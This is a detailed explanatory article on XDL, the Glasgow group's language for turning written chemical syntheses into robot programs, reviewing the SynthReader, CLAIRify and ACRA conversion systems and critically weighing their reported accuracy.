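# XDL, the chemical description language behind Chemify: how written syntheses become robot programs

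## What XDL is and how it controls a synthesis robot

XDL, the Chemical Description Language, is a computer language for writing down a chemical synthesis so that a robot can carry it out. Lee Cronin's research group at the University of Glasgow created it. The X stands for the Greek letter chi, pronounced to rhyme with "sky", so the name is also written χDL. An XDL file lists the operations in order, with the amounts, temperatures and times for each. It is plain text in XML, a tag-based format that many programs use to exchange data. The file contains no details of any particular robot, so separate software combines it with a description of the machine to produce commands for that machine's pumps, valves and heaters.

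Chemists normally record a synthesis in prose. A paper's methods section tells another chemist roughly what to do and relies on the reader's training for the rest. In *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics*, Hammer, Leonov and colleagues (2021) note that most published procedures leave out details such as stirring rate and addition rate, and that "room temperature" can obscure an actual temperature that affects the result. A robot needs a value for each of these details, which a chemist would fill in from habit.

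Synthesis robots also lacked a common language. Mehr, Craven and colleagues set out XDL in full in their 2020 paper, *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*. They observed that every company or laboratory with an automated platform had its own instruction set, with no obvious link in meaning to anyone else's or to the chemical literature. Automating a synthesis therefore replaced bench work with programming, and the resulting program ran on only one kind of machine.

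The Glasgow group knew this from its own robot, the Chemputer, which moves liquids between standard laboratory modules with pumps and valves. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019), Steiner and colleagues used it to make three drug compounds: the antihistamine diphenhydramine hydrochloride, the epilepsy drug rufinamide, and sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra. The design is based on a simplification Cronin explained to the magazine Chemistry World, that organic synthesis generally has only four stages (reaction, workup, separation and purification), so a machine with modules for those four should cover most of what an organic chemist does. The team programmed the Chemputer in a language called Chemical Assembly, or ChASM, and a program called the Chempiler used a map of the machine to send each instruction to the right module.

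That worked, but Mehr and colleagues pointed out that somebody had to translate each procedure by hand into low-level hardware commands. This was slow and error-prone, and it took both programming skill and detailed knowledge of the robot's operations. They developed XDL so that chemists could describe procedures in a vocabulary close to the one they already use in print and leave the hardware details to software.

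Chemify grew out of this work. The competing-interests note in Mehr and colleagues' paper already lists Cronin as founder of Chemify Ltd; the company spun out of the university in 2022, with Cronin as chief executive. It opened its first "Chemifarm", an automated synthesis facility in Glasgow, in June 2025 and raised $50 million in a Series B round that October. DCVC, a venture firm that backs Chemify, says the company is building synthesis hardware that uses XDL, and hopes the language will be to such machines what HTML is to a web browser.

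### What is in an XDL file

*ReFF* (2024), a paper on making language models keep to strict formats, describes the three mandatory sections of an XDL file. The Hardware section lists the vessels that can hold the reaction mixture. These vessels are virtual, so "reactor" does not yet refer to a specific physical reactor. The Reagents section lists every chemical the procedure uses, and the Procedure section lists the actions in order.

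Each action is a step, which is one named operation with a set of properties. By 2020, Mehr and colleagues had implemented 44 top-level steps, including Add, Separate and Evaporate. A 2026 article from the Glasgow group, *Chemputer and chemputation*, sorts the steps of 117 synthesis routes into a finite set of categories and compares the result to a computer's instruction set. This is some evidence that such a short list is enough for chemistry in general, but the group had already run all 117 routes in XDL, so the sample could hardly have included a synthesis that the language cannot express.

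To illustrate the system, Mehr and colleagues take a sentence of ordinary laboratory prose. "Acetic acid (125 mL) was added with stirring", it begins, "and the mixture heated at 87 °C for 15 hours." Written as XDL, it comes to two steps and a few declarations:

```
<Synthesis>
  <Hardware>
    <Component id="reactor" type="reactor"/>
  </Hardware>
  <Reagents>
    <Reagent name="acetic acid"/>
  </Reagents>
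  <Procedure>
    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="acetic acid"
         volume="125 mL" stir="true"/>
    <HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="87 °C"
               time="15 h" stir="true"/>
  </Procedure>
</Synthesis>
```

The step names and the properties for vessel, reagent, volume, temperature and time match the XDL examples in *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023), although those examples sometimes put a liquid's quantity under "amount" and sometimes under "volume". The declarations here are the bare minimum, and the stirring property is a simple way to write a choice that Mehr and colleagues' illustration places inside the step.

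Even this small translation involves a judgement, because a program can follow every rule of XDL and still not do what the chemist meant. In the prose, "with stirring" describes the addition. Most chemists would assume that the stirring continues through the 15 hours of heating, but this isn't stated, and a file with the second stirring property set to "false" would be just as valid. Mehr and colleagues' drawing of the system shows this choice, with "without stirring" and "with stirring" as options for the heating step.

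The chemist makes such choices in ChemIDE, the group's editor, which displays each step as a simple English sentence with the changeable parts highlighted. A drying step might read "Dry contents of reactor for 1 h", and the user can click the vessel or the time to change it. Each edit changes the underlying XML, which the user can also open directly. ChemIDE is designed so that a chemist who has never programmed can correct a procedure, including one that SynthReader, the group's text-to-XDL converter, has produced from a published paper.

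The phrase "the mixture" in the acetic acid sentence also presumes that the reactor already has something in it. A list of actions alone would not track those contents, so XDL's software keeps a running record of the hardware and the chemicals in each vessel at every point in the procedure. After the Add step, the record for the reactor lists whatever earlier steps put there plus 125 mL of acetic acid. SynthReader combines this record with a table of physical properties to work out the temperature at which a mixture will reflux (boil under a condenser that returns the vapour), or which liquid layer is which in a separation. The software derives the record from the program, so it would be wrong if a reagent bottle were empty.

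Chemists had machine-readable formats before XDL. Reaction SMILES encodes the starting materials and products of a reaction as a line of text, and the older Chemical Markup Language can store a procedure as a sequence of actions. Mehr and colleagues claim that XDL is new because an XDL file is complete enough to execute. Hammer and colleagues make the same distinction between XDL and the Open Reaction Database, a public repository for training machine-learning models. The database's organisers do not intend it to hold action sequences for robots.

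### From file to robot commands

To run the acetic acid fragment, the software has to compile it. It combines the fragment with a description of one real robot, called the hardware graph, and works out every command to send to that robot. Hammer and colleagues explain that each module (a pump, a valve, a reactor, a flask) is a node in the graph with its own network address, and each route that material can take is an edge between two nodes. An edge is usually a tube, but it can also be the path of a robot arm.

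The software first infers from the procedure what hardware and reagents are needed. The acetic acid fragment requires a reactor with a stirrer, a flask of acetic acid, a pump and valve to connect the two, and a heater that can reach 87 °C. The software then compares these requirements with a template graph of the user's platform. If the two are compatible, it adapts the template into a graph for this procedure and assigns each step to the modules that will perform it. If not, it reports which modules are missing or don't meet the specification, and the chemist can change the platform or the procedure.

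The software then expands each step into a tree, with the step as the chemist wrote it at the top and simpler steps below, down to operations that the hardware can execute directly. The step's properties determine which branches appear. On a Chemputer, the Add step would become roughly this sequence: start the stirrer, set the valves so that the pump draws from the acetic acid flask, fill the syringe, switch the valves towards the reactor, empty the syringe, and repeat the transfer until the pump has moved 125 mL. For HeatChill, the Chemputer would set the temperature, wait for the reactor to reach it, and then wait 15 hours.

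Larger steps need more care because the software has to pass a property of the whole step to the correct substep. Mehr and colleagues give the example of Recrystallize, which purifies a solid by dissolving it in hot solvent and letting it crystallise as the solution cools. It consists of heating, stirring and cooling. A chemist who specifies a recrystallisation time means the cooling period, after the solid has dissolved, so the software passes that time to the cooling substep, not the heating one.

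Some of the commands aren't in the chemist's procedure. All liquids in a Chemputer travel through a shared backbone of pumps and valves, so traces of one reagent could contaminate the next. To prevent this, the software inserts cleaning steps, using the order of operations and a set of chemical compatibility rules to determine where they belong and which solvent to use. Published procedures wouldn't mention these steps because a chemist uses separate glassware, and they might be unnecessary on a different robot.

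The output is a platform-specific file with the extension XDLEXE. With the code the Cronin Group has released, the user needs only three Python calls, which load the XDL file, prepare it for a given graph, and execute it on a platform controller. Before the real run, the group also runs the procedure in a software simulation as a final check.

The software flags any action that the robot cannot perform. Mehr and colleagues connected XDL to a second machine in their laboratory that had no modules for heating or filtering, so the acetic acid fragment would fail there at its second step. This check only compares one file with another, so it can miss mistakes in the procedure. If 87 °C were mistyped as 870 °C, the software would report an error because that is beyond the range of any ordinary hotplate, but a procedure with 78 °C would compile without an error.

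The same limit applies to the physical setup, which Mehr and colleagues say is the chemist's responsibility. The chemist has to prepare the reagents, connect each bottle and piece of glassware to the right position on the backbone, and make sure the assembled machine matches the graph. If the flask at the acetic acid position holds something else, the robot will still run every command as written.

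### Sensors, conditions and reusable procedures

The automated procedures of 2020 were mostly fixed sequences. XDL could already run separate branches at the same time, and Mehr and colleagues expected that steps responding to live measurements would eventually allow ordinary laboratory practices such as adding a reagent until the colour changes. In *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, Leonov, Hammer and colleagues (2024) built such steps, which they call dynamic steps, and fitted the Chemputer with inexpensive sensors for colour, temperature, acidity, conductivity and the presence of liquid in a tube. A dynamic step checks the state of the reaction while it runs and produces its next substeps accordingly, whereas an ordinary step expands into the same commands every time.

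Their clearest test was the oxidation of a thioether (a sulfur compound) with hydrogen peroxide, a reaction that gives off enough heat to run out of control. The published procedure required the mixture to stay below 75 °C while the peroxide was added. With a temperature probe in the flask, the dynamic addition step could pause whenever the reading climbed too high, and the robot completed the addition on a 25-gram scale, ten times the original, without crossing the limit. The procedure then called for heating the mixture to 85 °C, and when the robot did this, the probe recorded an uncontrolled release of heat. The safeguard covered only the addition, because nobody had written a dynamic step for the heating.

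Sensors can also replace a fixed reaction time. Leonov and colleagues used a step called DoUntil, which repeats the steps inside it until a criterion is met, for a reaction that consumes iodine and so loses its colour as it finishes. A fixed colour threshold was unreliable because the light in the room changed. The rate of colour change was a better signal, although they calculated the published rate curve after the run.

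The team then connected analytical instruments and let an optimisation algorithm change the numerical values in an XDL file between runs. In one case, 30 experiments on the Ugi four-component reaction raised the yield by 38% relative to the published starting conditions. The optimisation produces another XDL file containing the improved values.

A dynamic step handles a decision inside one operation. In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) added something like the "if" of ordinary programming to XDL, so that a procedure can choose between different operations. Their Measure step compares a sensor reading with a given value and stores the result as true or false under a label. Any later step can have a "condition" property with that label, and the robot skips the step if the condition isn't met. For example, a procedure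 can measure the colour of a mixture, quench the reaction (stop it chemically) if the mixture has turned red, and transfer the mixture elsewhere if it hasn't.

Once XDL had conditions and loops, Gahler and colleagues set out to show that it is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any algorithm a general-purpose computer can run, given enough memory and time. They used a Chemputer with a camera to add 5 and 3 in binary and get 8, with rows of vials serving as the memory of a simple computer and coloured liquids as the symbols. From this they argue that a Turing-complete synthesis machine able to perform any unit operation could make any substance with a known route. That claim depends mostly on the machine being able to perform any unit operation, because Turing completeness is a property of the control logic. As the same paper acknowledges, a procedure that needs chromatography will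 only run on a platform with a chromatography module. The 2026 journal version of *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* also describes platforms that operate without sensors as "dangerous and not universal".

The blueprint may be the more useful addition for everyday synthesis. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) introduced it. A blueprint is like a function in programming. It is a general procedure with blanks for the reagents and for parameters such as reaction time, and it states quantities as ratios between reagents. The chemist supplies the scale and the actual starting material, with its density and molecular weight, and the software calculates the masses and volumes. Blueprints come close to an idea Mehr and colleagues had in 2020,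 a library of steps named after whole reactions, such as "SuzukiCoupling".

The team tested the idea on three related catalysts, small organic molecules that steer a reaction towards one of two mirror-image products. Each takes three reactions to make: adding a magnesium-based reagent that the robot prepares itself, removing a protecting group with acid, and attaching a silicon-containing group. The Chemputer ran each sequence without interruption in 34 to 38 hours and produced 2.1 to 3.5 grams, with overall yields of 58%, 77% and 46%. An expert chemist following the same procedure by hand for the second catalyst got 83%, close to the robot's 77%. However, this compares only one run of each, and the chemist was making the version that contains both mirror-image forms.

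The blueprints needed changes to work for all three catalysts. The acid that removed the protecting group from the first catalyst gave side products or decomposition with the other two. The team had to find out that hydrogen chloride worked instead, but switching to it meant changing one input in the code rather than rewriting the procedure. They later found that a different workup also gave better results, and ended up with two separate blueprints for that stage.

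Šiaučiulis and colleagues also added loops and scheduling. A Repeat block runs a blueprint over a list of reagents or conditions, and queues let independent operations run in parallel while specifying which ones must wait for others. They used both to recycle the third catalyst, which loses its activity if it sits too long in the mildly acidic reaction mixture. The robot used one dose of catalyst for four rounds of a reaction over nearly 28 hours, purifying the product of one round while the next was running. They made the first round shorter and the fourth longer because the catalyst worked faster at the start than at the end. When they ran the same operations one after another, the catalyst decomposed further and the later rounds deteriorated rapidly.

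## SynthReader: converting published procedures by rules

A chemist can build an XDL file step by step in ChemIDE, but this is slow when the procedure is already published. SynthReader turns the published text into a draft for the chemist to correct. Mehr and colleagues built it mostly from rules. Much of the progress in language processing by 2020 came from training models on large collections of labelled text, but they knew of no such collection for this task. Creating one would have meant labelling a great many procedures with the final list of actions and details that a robot needs.

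Chemists write methods sections in regular language, which also suited a rule-based approach. *ChemicalTagger* (Hawizy, Jessop and colleagues, 2011), a program that labels the parts of a chemical text, had already relied on this "highly formulaic style".

### From a sentence to XDL steps

The Glasgow group's patent application, *AUTOMATED CHEMICAL SYNTHESIS PLATFORM* (2023), describes the algorithm in detail. The software first tidies the text, for example by removing analytical data and turning number words into numerals. It then goes through three phases: tagging, interpretation and conversion.

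Tagging attaches a label to each piece of text. In Mehr and colleagues' sentence about heating acetic acid, a number followed by "mL" is a volume, a number followed by "°C" is a temperature, and "added" and "heated" are actions. Larger patterns then combine these pieces. A reagent with its volume in brackets becomes a subject, and "for 15 hours" becomes a modifier, a phrase that changes how the robot should perform an action. SynthReader has 16,582 patterns. The team wrote some by hand and generated most by combining shorter fragments.

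Reagent names are harder because nobody could list them all. "Acetic acid" is on a list of common names, and the software also checks the neighbouring words, so it would tag "glacial acetic acid" as a whole. For names that aren't on the list, it uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each clue as independent of the others. The clues are fragments of two, three or four letters. A fragment such as "chlo" is common in reagent names and rare in ordinary English. The team took the frequencies for reagent names from Reaxys, a commercial chemistry database, and those for ordinary English from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of general prose. The probability that a fragment *f* comes from a reagent name (*R*) and not from other text (*N*) is

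$$P(R\mid f)=\frac{P(f\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(f\mid R)\,P(R)+P(f\mid N)\,P(N)}$$

The software averages this over all the fragments in a phrase and tags the phrase as a reagent if the average is above a threshold. It can therefore identify a compound that isn't on any list, but only if the name is spelled like other reagent names.

In the interpretation phase, the software matches patterns against whole clauses and attaches each modifier to a nearby action. For the acetic acid sentence, the result would look roughly like this:

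```
add     subject: acetic acid (125 mL)    modifier:  with stirring
heat    subject: the mixture             modifiers: at 87 °C, for 15 hours
```

This phase also resolves references to earlier text. For an instruction such as "heat to this temperature", the software searches backwards for the last phrase with a temperature tag.

Conversion turns each action into one or more XDL steps, here Add and HeatChill, and checks that each step has the properties it needs. To assign vessels, the software assumes that one reaction mixture moves through a series of them. It starts with the steps that can only happen in one kind of vessel, such as filtration, works out the remaining vessels from those, and adds a transfer wherever the vessel changes.

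### Filling in what the prose leaves out

The synthesis of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, shows how SynthReader supplies missing details. The published procedure includes refluxing a mixture of diethylamine and toluene for an hour but gives no temperature. SynthReader uses the boiling point of the solvent in the vessel, or of the last one added if there are several. Here that was toluene, so the program set the temperature to 110.6 °C. This was high enough because diethylamine boils at about 55 °C, so the mixture boils below toluene's boiling point. If the lower-boiling liquid had been added last, the same rule could have given a temperature too low for reflux.

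To separate two liquids, the software compares the density of the solvent already in the mixture with that of the liquid being added. Toluene is less dense than water, so when the robot washes the toluene solution with water, it keeps the top layer and sends the bottom one to waste. A conductivity sensor detects the boundary between the layers during the run.

Density determines which layer is on top, but the software uses the verb to determine which layer contains the product. A wash leaves the product where it is and the added liquid is waste, whereas an extraction moves the product into the added liquid. Later in the lidocaine procedure, acid draws the lidocaine out of the toluene and into water. The procedure then calls for washing the toluene layer once more with water and combining the aqueous extracts, so the chemist wants to keep the water from this wash. Someone on the team changed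 "washed" to "extracted" so that the software would keep it. With the original word, the software could have produced valid XDL that discarded product. Mehr and colleagues write that they fed in the "unmodified" procedure, but the patent application lists this one-word correction.

The corrected translation still differs from the prose. The original gives no volume for the sodium hydroxide that neutralises the acid, and the program adds 20 mL, a sensible amount because it matches the 20 mL of equally concentrated acid used earlier. But the program also uses 20 mL for the final rinse, where the original again gives no volume, so this looks like a default value rather than a calculated one. The original also says to add the base "in portions" and to keep the mixture below 20 °C. The translation cools the vessel to 10 °C and then adds the base in a single step, with no temperature limit.

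### How much of the literature SynthReader could process

Mehr and colleagues tested SynthReader on 42 published procedures, measuring how many of the actions and details it recovered. They scored each procedure twice, first as published and again after revising the text, and recorded what fraction of the words they had changed. They plotted the spread of the results but did not state an overall accuracy in the text. The scores after revision show how well SynthReader does when someone who knows which wording it accepts has edited the procedure, so they mean little unless the reader also knows how much was rewritten.

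A larger test used all 559 procedures from volume 77 onward of *Organic Syntheses*, a journal whose procedures other chemists repeat before publication. SynthReader processed 523 of them (94%) without a fatal error. The test counted only fatal errors, so a conversion that left out a reagent or gave the wrong temperature would still count as a success.

The team then used the 523 translations to estimate how many procedures a robot could run as it gained hardware modules. In both the paper's text and its chart, seven modules are enough for about 90% of the procedures, but the figures for six modules differ. The text gives about 60% for the six most basic modules, with a low-temperature module adding another 30%. The chart shows 304 procedures (58%) with five modules, 416 (80%) with six and 469 (90%) with seven. Both sets of figures depend on the translations being correct. If SynthReader missed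 the one step that needed extreme cold, the procedure would appear to run on a simpler machine than it requires.

### The 12 syntheses and the edits behind them

The team then ran 12 translated literature procedures on the Chemputer. They describe three in detail: the syntheses of lidocaine; Dess-Martin periodinane, an oxidising reagent that chemists often prepare fresh; and AlkylFluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules.

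| Compound | Yield on the Chemputer | Yield in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Lidocaine | 53% | Not stated in the procedure |
| Dess-Martin periodinane | 52% | 74% |
| AlkylFluor | 23% over five steps | About 52% (published stages of 90%, 86%, 81% and 83%, multiplied together) |

The robot made all three compounds, but its yields were well below the published values for the two compounds that could be compared. The lidocaine yield is also the best of three attempts, which ranged from 43% to 53%. The periodinane comparison is imperfect because the published 74% yield comes from a route that used a different oxidant in its first stage. The Chemputer carried out the first four steps of the AlkylFluor synthesis together, and the team ran the fifth separately, using the intermediate from the first run and salts they had dried beforehand.

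These results don't show how much of the shortfall came from the translation, because the team had edited the procedures first. Mehr and colleagues say that the syntheses needed no additional programming, which is true in the sense that the team edited the English text. Some edits adapted a procedure to the machine. For AlkylFluor, the team raised a cooling temperature from −40 °C to −35 °C to suit the hardware and supplied some solid reagents as ready-made solutions. They also replaced "filter cake" with "gummy precipitate", a keyword that makes the software draw off less solvent during filtration so that the filter doesn't clog.

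Other edits required knowledge of the chemistry that better text processing would not have supplied. The periodinane synthesis combined procedures from three sources, so the team had to rescale the later stages to match the expected output of the earlier ones. They also specified vigorous stirring because the starting material tends to get trapped in foam, and cut a drying time from 16 hours to 2 because the next stage needed moist material.

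The group later became less concerned with literal translation. For *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (2022), Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues prepared every procedure with ChemIDE, which includes the text-to-XDL tool. They aimed for a process that made the target molecule, whether or not it followed the original wording exactly. Even the detailed procedures from *Organic Syntheses* needed some further development.

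### What the rules miss

SynthReader leaves a phrase out of the XDL file when it has no pattern for it. The remaining steps can still form a valid program, and nothing in the file marks the gap. The patent application describes a partial safeguard: showing the user any phrases that the software hasn't used. In its example, the user sees the misspelling "healted" and corrects it to "heated". This check wouldn't catch a phrase that the software used but misinterpreted, such as "washed" in the lidocaine procedure.

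An outside chemistry blogger tried the public online translator within days of the paper's publication and described the results in *On synthesis translators* (2020). In a simple reaction from a US patent, the translator failed to identify the starting material and the base. In a second patent procedure, it left out three days of stirring, so the program went straight from adding the reagents to filtering. The blogger then tried procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, and none of them worked.

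The blogger suspected that verb tense was to blame, since the website asked for the past tense and *Organic Syntheses* uses the present. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lidocaine and periodinane procedures that the Glasgow group translated include passages in the present tense. The post doesn't directly contradict the 94% figure, because the blogger didn't report how many procedures they tried or what counted as working, and a translation can avoid a fatal error and still be useless to a chemist.

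Machi, Akiyama and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for reviewing the results of automated conversion*, ran a more careful test at Hokkaido University. They chose six procedures from *Organic Syntheses* that a commercial robot could perform. Two organic chemists and an information scientist wrote the correct XDL for each synthesis, leaving out purification. SynthReader found 34 of the 65 actions stated in the text, and got all the details right for only 22 of those. It also found 2 of 12 stirring actions that the text implied but didn't state. According to the supplementary data, it missed all seven actions involving inert gas, which protects sensitive chemicals from air. Six procedures is a small sample, but omissions like these could ruin a reaction.

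Machi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to names and relationships missing from SynthReader's templates. Their own converter also writes XDL by rules, but it first labels the text with a trained model. It found 41 of the 65 stated actions, and 50 when people checked and corrected the labels. Labelling errors therefore caused much of the loss in their system.

Researchers at IBM had already tried training a model for the whole task. In July 2020, three months before the SynthReader paper appeared, *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* (Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues, 2020) described a neural network that translates sentences from patents into lists of actions. Labelled text was scarce, so the researchers used rules to generate a large, imperfect training set, then refined the model with sentences labelled by hand. Those sentences and the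 352 test sentences came from the same set of 1,764.

The refined model got every action and detail right in 60.8% of the test sentences, compared with 21.9% for IBM's own rules. The test was biased against the rules because the team had deliberately picked sentences that they handled poorly, and it didn't directly measure SynthReader's performance. Comparing versions of the model is more informative. Training on the rule-generated data alone gave 24.7%, and training on the hand-labelled sentences alone gave 37.8%. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, and the hand-labelled set was small enough for a research group to produce. The lack of a large labelled collection was therefore less of an obstacle than the Glasgow team had thought.

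The IBM model made a different kind of mistake. It failed to flag any of the sentences that the annotators had marked as describing operations outside its set of actions. One such sentence described crystallising a product, briefly boiling the mixture with activated carbon and filtering it while hot. The model returned an ordinary recrystallisation followed by a filtration that keeps the solid. This reads like a sensible procedure, but it omits the carbon treatment, and in a hot filtration of this kind the product is in the liquid.

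The model's output also wasn't ready for a robot. Vaucher and colleagues deliberately left out glassware and equipment, and they noted that ways to infer missing solvents, quantities and times still needed to be developed. SynthReader tries to fill in some of these missing details with its vessel assignments and solvent tables.

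## Language models that write XDL: CLAIRify and ACRA

SynthReader can only convert wording that its patterns cover. A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text or code in response to a prompt, can handle much more varied prose. But in early 2023, the leading models couldn't write XDL. Skreta and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave OpenAI's GPT-3 ten procedures with only the instruction "Convert to XDL". GPT-3 reworded most of them. At best, it produced some tags unrelated to chemistry. An OpenAI model for writing code gave more structured output, but it was still nonsense.

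The likely reason is that GPT-3 had seen almost no XDL. In *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) reviewed 111 papers and attributed much of the models' poor performance in specialised languages to scarce training data. One remedy is to train a model further on procedures paired with correct XDL, but the Glasgow group couldn't find a labelled collection of this kind in 2020. The Toronto group instead built CLAIRify, which puts the rules of XDL into the prompt and checks the result with a second program.

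### How CLAIRify corrects its drafts

CLAIRify works in a loop:

1. The language model receives a description of XDL (the file structure, the available steps and the properties that each step accepts) and the procedure to convert. The user can also list the available hardware and reagents.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The verifier, an ordinary rule-based program, checks the draft and lists any errors.
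4. If there are errors, the model receives the original prompt again, along with the draft and the error list, and writes a new draft.
5. The loop ends when the verifier finds no errors. After ten rounds without success, CLAIRify gives up.

The verifier first checks that the draft is readable XML. It then checks that every step exists in XDL, that each step has its mandatory properties, and that the step accepts any other properties it is given. Finally, it checks that the file declares every vessel and reagent it uses and, if the user has supplied a list, that all of them are on it. The verifier doesn't suggest corrections. *Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), the longer journal account of CLAIRify, explains that choosing the right correction requires an understanding of what the procedure means, which a rule-based program doesn't have.

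GPT-3 could write XML, and its errors were mostly in the details of XDL. Across 108 research procedures, the verifier reported 306 missing properties and 174 properties that the step didn't accept, but only 6 drafts that weren't readable XML.

Skreta and colleagues also used ten procedures to test how much the model needed to know about its mistakes:

| What the model received after a failed draft | Procedures converted |
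|---|---|
| The draft and a statement that it was incorrect | 0% |
| The latest error list, without the draft | 30% |
| All the error lists so far, without the drafts | 50% |
| The draft and its error list | 100% |

Ten procedures are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, and the team used this test to choose the design. But the model clearly needed both the draft and a specific list of its errors.

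### CLAIRify compared with SynthReader

The main test used 108 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, all under 1,000 characters because GPT-3 limited the length of its input. CLAIRify converted 105 of them and SynthReader converted 92. A conversion counted as a success if it produced a non-empty program, so these figures don't measure whether the programs were correct.

To compare quality, the team showed chemists the two programs for each procedure without saying which system had written them. The chemists preferred CLAIRify's program 75 times and SynthReader's 13 times, and rated the other 20 pairs as about equal. The ten chemists were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Toronto and ETH Zürich. They judged the first 20 procedures as a group, and only one chemist judged each of the rest. The comparison may not have been fully blind, because each system's programs have recognisable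 features. In the published examples, for instance, SynthReader calls its vessel "reactor" and CLAIRify uses "V1" and "V2".

CLAIRify also converted a full set of 40 household experiments, such as mixing vinegar with red cabbage juice, while SynthReader converted none of them. The experiments were written as simple commands, but SynthReader's patterns were designed for reports of finished work.

The team ran some of the household programs on a robot arm, using a separate planner to turn each XDL step into arm movements. The robot changed the colour of cabbage juice with vinegar and with baking soda, and mixed lemonade. Yoshikawa and colleagues later used the robot to measure how much salt, sugar and alum dissolve in water. It added about 10 grams of water at a time, stirred, and used a camera to check whether the liquid had become clearer. When stirring no longer made the liquid clearer,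 the solid had already dissolved.

The results differed from reference values by 7.2% for salt, 11.2% for sugar and 12.3% for alum. Yoshikawa and colleagues attribute most of the error to the size of each pour. The experiments also took place at 25 °C, while the reference values are for 20 °C. In another run, the robot dissolved alum in hot water, and crystals formed as the solution cooled.

The solubility experiment needed a measurement of cloudiness that XDL didn't have. The team added it to the XDL description in the prompt, and the model used it correctly without retraining. With SynthReader, somebody would have had to write new patterns.

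These runs show that CLAIRify's programs can control a robot, but only for simple experiments. The team never intended to run the 108 research procedures, so the comparison with SynthReader is based only on the programs' text.

### A valid program that cools the wrong flask

One of the paper's own examples shows how a program can pass the verifier and still be wrong. The procedure dissolves m-CPBA, an oxidising agent, in dichloromethane and cools the solution to 0 °C. The chemist then adds a solution of a second compound dropwise. Cooling and slow addition are standard ways to keep a reaction like this from overheating. Without its tags, the program that Skreta and colleagues print looks like this:

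```
Add        V1          m-CPBA, 200 mg
Add        V1          dichloromethane, 10 mL
HeatChill  V2          0 °C, 3 min
Add        V2          second compound, 150 mg
Add        V2          dichloromethane, 10 mL
Transfer   V2 to V1
```

The program has the right reagents and amounts, and it prepares the two solutions separately, which the written procedure only implies. SynthReader produced a far worse version, with a single step that added a compound with a shortened name and a volume of zero. But CLAIRify's program appears to chill V2, which is still empty, and leave the m-CPBA in V1 at room temperature. It also omits the instruction to add the second solution dropwise, so the robot could add it all at once.

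Yoshikawa and colleagues print the same program with V1 in the chilling step, so V2 may have been a typing error in the first paper. Their version still omits "dropwise" and has no instruction to keep V1 cold during the transfer. It also keeps the three minutes, which aren't in the original procedure. The verifier would accept both versions because V1 and V2 are both declared vessels and HeatChill can act on either.

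The Toronto group lists several other kinds of mistake:

- CLAIRify sometimes used the same vessel for two steps without washing it in between.
- It copied conditions as text, with "boiling point" as a temperature and "until it becomes white" as a time.
- It often misread "2 × 10 mL", which means two washes of 10 mL each, and wrote a single wash.
- When a procedure gave no volume for a wash, it wrote 0 mL.

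More rules would easily catch some of these errors, and the group suggests several, including a table of boiling points like the one SynthReader already had. The misread wash is harder to catch because a single 10 mL wash is a reasonable step, so a checker would have to compare it with the prose to find the mistake.

The chemists found more wrong actions but fewer missing ones in CLAIRify's programs than in SynthReader's, and they gave more weight to missing actions when choosing between programs. That priority is sensible if someone will correct the program by hand, but less reassuring if the program goes straight to a robot, which would carry out the wrong actions too.

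### Helping chemists correct the program

Machi and colleagues reran CLAIRify with a newer model, GPT-4o, on the six procedures they had used to test SynthReader. CLAIRify found 60 of the 65 stated actions, compared with SynthReader's 34, but got all the details right for only 38. In two of the six procedures, it consistently left out details such as the amounts of reagents. It also found 6 of the 12 implied stirring actions. Under the scoring rules, a program could omit "dropwise" and still count as fully correct.

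Neither kind of converter was reliable, so Machi and colleagues built a tool to help chemists correct the output. It highlights the actions, substances and conditions in the original text and shows two XDL versions beside it, one from CLAIRify and one from the team's own rule-based converter. The chemist starts from the better version and copies in steps from the other where needed.

Together, the two versions contained 48 of the 65 actions with all details right, 10 more than CLAIRify alone. This figure assumes that the chemist always recognises which version is correct. For the other 17 actions, the chemist would have to work from the original text. The experiment didn't include anyone editing a program with the tool, so it doesn't show how much time the tool saves or how many errors remain after editing. Machi and colleagues warn that reviewers need to check the vessels closely when a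 procedure uses more than one, and that deciding when to add stirring that the text doesn't mention, and for how long, takes expertise in chemistry.

### ACRA: from a paper to a simulated run

ACRA, short for Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents, uses another language model for much of this checking. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes it as a group of agents, each a language model with its own instructions and sources of information. The Glasgow group posted a first version of the paper, *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models*, in October 2024, and the published system still uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

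The scraping agent reads a whole paper and its supporting files in pieces, and collects the procedures, chemical names and analytical data. The procedure agent then fills in missing information from chemical databases and classifies each procedure as ready to run, a general recipe (like the blueprints in XDL) or incomplete. ACRA extracted 717 procedures from ten papers and classed 427 as ready to run, 89 as general recipes and 201 as incomplete.

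Those counts are rough. Pagel and colleagues checked the sorting by hand and found it 67.5% accurate on what they report as 39 procedures. (No whole number out of 39 gives that percentage, but 27 out of 40 does.) Most mistakes involved chemicals that the source paper referred to ambiguously, or procedures that relied on general instructions elsewhere in that paper.

The XDL agent writes the program, which must then pass three checks. A parser checks the XDL for errors, much like CLAIRify's verifier, and also catches badly defined units. A critique agent compares the program with the original procedure to find steps that are missing or out of order. Finally, the software simulates running the program on a particular robot, which can reveal a temperature or stirring speed outside the machine's range. The XDL agent receives any errors and tries again, up to six times.

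Pagel and colleagues tested these checks on 150 procedures, in three random samples of 50 from CLAIRify's research set. That set has only 108 procedures, so some must have appeared more than once. ACRA produced valid XDL for 99.33% of the 150, and 94.67% passed all three checks, so seven valid programs failed one of the later checks.

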